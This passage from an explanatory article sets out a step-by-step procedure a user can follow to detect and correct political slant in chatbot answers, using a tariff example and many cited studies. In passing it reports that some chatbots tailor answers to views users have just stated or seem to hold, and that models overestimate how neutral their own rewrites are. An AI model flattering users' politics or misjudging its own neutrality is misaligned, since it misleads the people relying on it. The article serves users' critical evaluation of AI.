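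He doesn't tell the chatbot his estimate. Earlier research found that people are less likely to follow wrong AI advice if they have already made their own decision. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), that benefit seemed to disappear when the AI explained why its choice was better than the participant's.

Next, he separates the questions of fact (who pays for the tariff and how many jobs it protects) from the question of value (how much extra shoppers should pay to protect one job). He can't subtract points from a view of what is fair, as he can from a figure. He also can't fully separate fact from value, because choosing to ask about prices and jobs instead of, say, national security already reflects what he considers important.

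He then turns memory off and opens a new chat. Memory had only a small average effect in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, but turning it off takes seconds. Keeping his politics out of the chat matters more, since some systems adapt much more to views that users have just stated. These precautions don't remove the model's default slant.

### Asking from both sides

The chatbot tells him that domestic buyers bear 70% of the cost and cites four papers. He then opens two more blank chats, asking in one why domestic buyers end up paying for tariffs and in the other why foreign exporters do. These are paired prompts, like those in Anthropic's test. The answer about exporters cites two studies that the first answer left out.

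This step is useful partly because a user's wording can change the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models that anyone can download and 4.2% for closed models. Questions that contained a political assumption had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for the loaded terms.

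A user who asks a model for each side's case can compare the two answers to find evidence that appears in only one. The user shouldn't settle on the midpoint between them, because a model that follows instructions will argue for whichever side it was asked to. The comparison also won't reveal a study that both answers omit, and a user who doesn't know the subject can't tell that it's missing.

He then asks for the best evidence that 70% is too high and the best argument for keeping the tariff. The chatbot finds a third missing study and argues that the protected factory is the only large employer in its town.

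Hearing the other side's best case can change people's minds without making their views more accurate. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people's opinions shifted more after talking with a chatbot that opposed their view than after talking with either of the other two types tested. In this step, the user asks the model to slant its answer, and current models are persuasive when they argue for a side. People with firm views may instead become entrenched, as some did in Wise and colleagues' experiment.

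It is safer to ask for both cases at equal length. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this format with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues. They had GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. The model's ordinary answers scored 0.60 and 0.72.

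This is good evidence that a balanced format seems fair to both sides, at least on most issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. But participants rated their approval of an answer, and they could approve of one that left out the best study.

A balanced answer can also be uninformative. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes answers that avoid visible bias by listing facts about both sides without weighing any of them. In an answer like that, the neighbour would read that the cost of tariffs "remains a significant debate". He should ask for each side's figures and the studies behind them.

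### Opening the sources

The neighbour now has seven papers, listed here with their estimates of domestic buyers' share of the cost.

| Paper (invented) | Domestic buyers' share | Where he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Study A, early draft | 76% | First answer |
| Study A, final version | 74% | First answer |
| Study B | 68% | First answer |
| Study C | 62% | First answer |
| Study D | 61% | Question about exporters |
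| Study E | 60% | Question about exporters |
| Study F | 59% | Request for the other side's best evidence |

When he opens them, he finds that one of the first four is a draft of another, so he drops the draft. He also finds that a retailers' association paid for Study B. Retailers who import goods have a reason to say that buyers pay for tariffs, but that alone doesn't make the figure wrong. He keeps the study because it uses the same method as the others. The remaining six average 64%.

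Opening sources also lets users catch ordinary mistakes. In Forum AI's test of four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government. Users who open sources can also spot partisan sites that look like local newspapers, which chatbots rarely identify as partisan.

But this step can reveal problems only in the sources a chatbot has cited. If the neighbour had only opened the links in the first answer, he would have dropped the draft and got an average of 68%. Most of the correction came from the three studies the first answer had left out.

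### Asking a second system

He puts his neutral question to another company's chatbot. Its answer is 68%, citing the final version of Study A and Studies B and C. These are the same three studies the first chatbot used, so the second answer isn't independent confirmation. If he had assumed that both chatbots were neutral and averaged their figures, he would have moved from 50% to about 67%, compared with 66% if he had trusted the first chatbot alone.

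A second system helps less if its slant tends to go the same way as the first one's. When two slants have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The table uses a standard deviation of 10 points and assumes that the slants follow bell curves centred on zero.

| Correlation between the slants | Standard deviation of their average | Questions on which both slant the same way |
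|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 50% |
| 0.63 | 9.0 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second system removes only about 5% of the slant's typical size, compared with 29% if the slants were independent. Adding more systems hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would reduce the standard deviation only to 8.9. In the tariff model, adding a second system reduces a cautious reader's typical error from 7.5 points to 7.1. A reader who thought the two systems were independent would believe it had fallen to 6.2.

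Nobody has measured this correlation directly, but models do take similar positions. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political proposals, such as adopting the euro. They scored how strongly each model's texts supported each proposal. The average correlation between one model's scores and those of the other models was between 0.77 and 0.82 for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and ChatGPT's model, and 0.63 for Grok.

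These figures are for positions, and slants may be less closely correlated, because two accurate models with no slant would also agree with each other. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that much of the similarity measured in an earlier paper came from models answering the same prompt. A correlation of 0.8 between slants is therefore a plausible assumption rather than an estimate.

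Models also share factual errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one OpenAI model and three Claude models on 46 difficult questions, six of which all four got wrong. When the OpenAI model and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it, though the sample was too small to establish how often this happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a user who picks the two best systems may be picking two that make the same mistakes.

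Choosing a system that leans the other way helps more, because opposite leans partly cancel out. Few systems do apart from Grok, the exception in *PoliticsBench*. In Stray and colleagues' study, liberals approved of the ordinary answers from GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude more than conservatives did, by 6 to 12 points out of 100. Grok's gap was one point, but its answers favoured the liberal side on universal basic income and the conservative side on taxing the wealthy. The neighbour should therefore look for a test on trade, or compare past answers on TrackingAI, a public site that records models' replies to political questions.

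Grok is also a less predictable second opinion for conservatives. Timoneda found that it accommodated conservative users even on subjects they hadn't discussed, such as gun control. Conservatives should ask it in a blank chat too.

Several chatbots can also put pressure on a user. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people felt more social pressure from several AI agents than from one, and some said they felt excluded when the agents disagreed with them. Repetition may have a similar effect. Participants in a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), said they became more confident in an answer partly because ChatGPT repeated it, but asking follow-up questions didn't make them measurably more accurate.

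### Adjusting

The neighbour now combines his first guess of 50% with the studies' average of 64%. If he thinks this average is typically within about 5 points of the truth, then by the formula for a single source he should move 0.8 of the way from 50% to 64%, which gives 61.2%. The newspaper reader who knew that her paper's slant was six points reached the same figure.

The match depends on his finding all three missing studies. If he had found only Study D, the average would have been about 66%. If a published test showed that this chatbot overstates such figures by six points, he could subtract six from its original 70%, but subtracting six from the 64% would correct twice, because that figure already includes the missing studies. Doing the calculation on paper should help, because people who correct by feel tend to correct too little.

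He has no such formula for his view of the tariff itself, but he can check whether he could now explain the case for keeping it in words a supporter would accept. If he can and still opposes the tariff, the chatbot's slant is less likely to be the reason.

### Asking a model to remove its slant

Asking the chatbot to rewrite its answer without the slant would be quicker. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested how readers respond to such rewriting, using ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel.

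In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism". The 176 Republicans who read the headlines didn't find the new versions significantly less biased or more trustworthy. In the second, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a more conservative style. Where the original called the policy a licence to discriminate, the new version said that others viewed it as permitting discrimination. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals.

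The deeper rewriting therefore made readers on both sides slightly more receptive. But the researchers had asked for a style that suited conservatives, which is different from removing slant. They had also told the model not to add, remove or reorder facts, yet when a separate group of conservatives compared the versions, 38% of their judgments were that a factual claim had changed. And because the model wasn't allowed to add facts, it couldn't restore anything the headlines had left out.

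The models also overestimated how well the rewriting worked. Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini simulate each participant and rate the same headlines. Simulated Republicans reported a clear fall in bias after the word swaps, but real Republicans didn't. After the deeper rewriting, simulated conservatives reported a fall of 0.96 points, nearly three times the 0.34 that real conservatives reported. Five other OpenAI models also overestimated the effect of the word swaps. A chatbot's claim that it has made a text neutral is therefore weak evidence that it has.

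Models can catch some of their own biases if the request is specific. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. When one of them, Gemma 4, critiqued its own grades for a bias related to length, its accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. But there is rarely a right answer to check political slant against, and models often describe their own slant wrongly. Asking "Which studies disagree with this answer?" is more useful than asking "Are you biased?" because the user can look up the studies.

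A general request for neutrality has a similar limit. It reduces the slant that users perceive, particularly among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab, but Harrison reports that a neutral stance can favour the status quo. The neighbour could therefore get an answer that implicitly favours keeping the tariff because it is already in force.

### Tools that compare models

Several tools ask more than one model at once. AIdas, a prototype described in Gazzetta's *Meet AIdas, our prototype AI bias training tool*, shows models' answers side by side with the sources they searched and cited. Users ask the same question with different political framings and score whether each answer stays consistent. They can also save the results and repeat the test later to see whether a model has changed. AIdas is the closest of these tools to the procedure here, but users have to contact Gazzetta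 to use the live version.

Two commercial products are called Model Council. In Microsoft's version, GPT and Claude research the same question, and the user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree and differ. Microsoft offers it only through an early-access programme. In Perplexity's version, three models answer the question and another combines their answers into one. According to Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plans can use it.

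According to Thomson Reuters, Perplexity's product treats agreement between models as a sign of confidence. That makes sense when the models' errors are independent, but not when they share a slant. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one answer must then be incomplete or wrong. A combined answer may also hide a study that only one model mentioned, so reading each model's answer separately is better for finding omissions.

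### Which steps researchers have tested

Researchers don't appear to have tested the whole procedure or shown that any step helps chatbot users correct for political slant. The table gives the closest evidence from users and a rough guess at how long each step takes.

| Step | Evidence from users | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write an estimate first | Tested on other kinds of decision, with mixed results | 1 minute |
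| Separate facts from values | No known test, only reasonable | 2 minutes |
| Turn memory off | Changes the answers, but no known test of users' accuracy | 1 minute |
| Ask from both sides | Tested on models, not as a check by users | 5 minutes |
| Ask for the strongest opposing case | Tested for approval and changes of opinion, not accuracy | 5 minutes |
| Open the sources | No known test for political slant | 10 minutes |
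| Ask a second system | Tested for social pressure, not for correction | 5 minutes |
| Adjust | Tested with art prices, where people removed about half the bias | 3 minutes |

### Who would bother

The steps take about half an hour for one question, and how much they improve accuracy depends on how slanted the answers are. In the tariff model, knowing the slant exactly would roughly halve a trusting reader's typical error if slant is typically 10 points. If slant is typically 3 points, it would reduce the error by only about half a point, and few people would spend half an hour for that improvement.

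A web search may be enough for plain facts, since it informed people as well as chatbots did in the UK AI Security Institute's trials. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. By that reasoning, if an independent body has already reviewed the research on tariffs, the neighbour should read its summary first and may not need the chatbot.

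The full procedure makes most sense for someone whose answer will affect others, such as a teacher preparing a lesson or a councillor about to vote. Someone with five minutes could still catch some omissions by writing down an estimate, asking the question from the other side and opening the source of the main figure.

The people who most need to do even this much may not be the most likely to do it. In the psychiatric study, the measures were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems. Chatbot users also tend to check answers that contradict their beliefs, so an opponent of tariffs is unlikely to spend half an hour checking a figure that supports his view.
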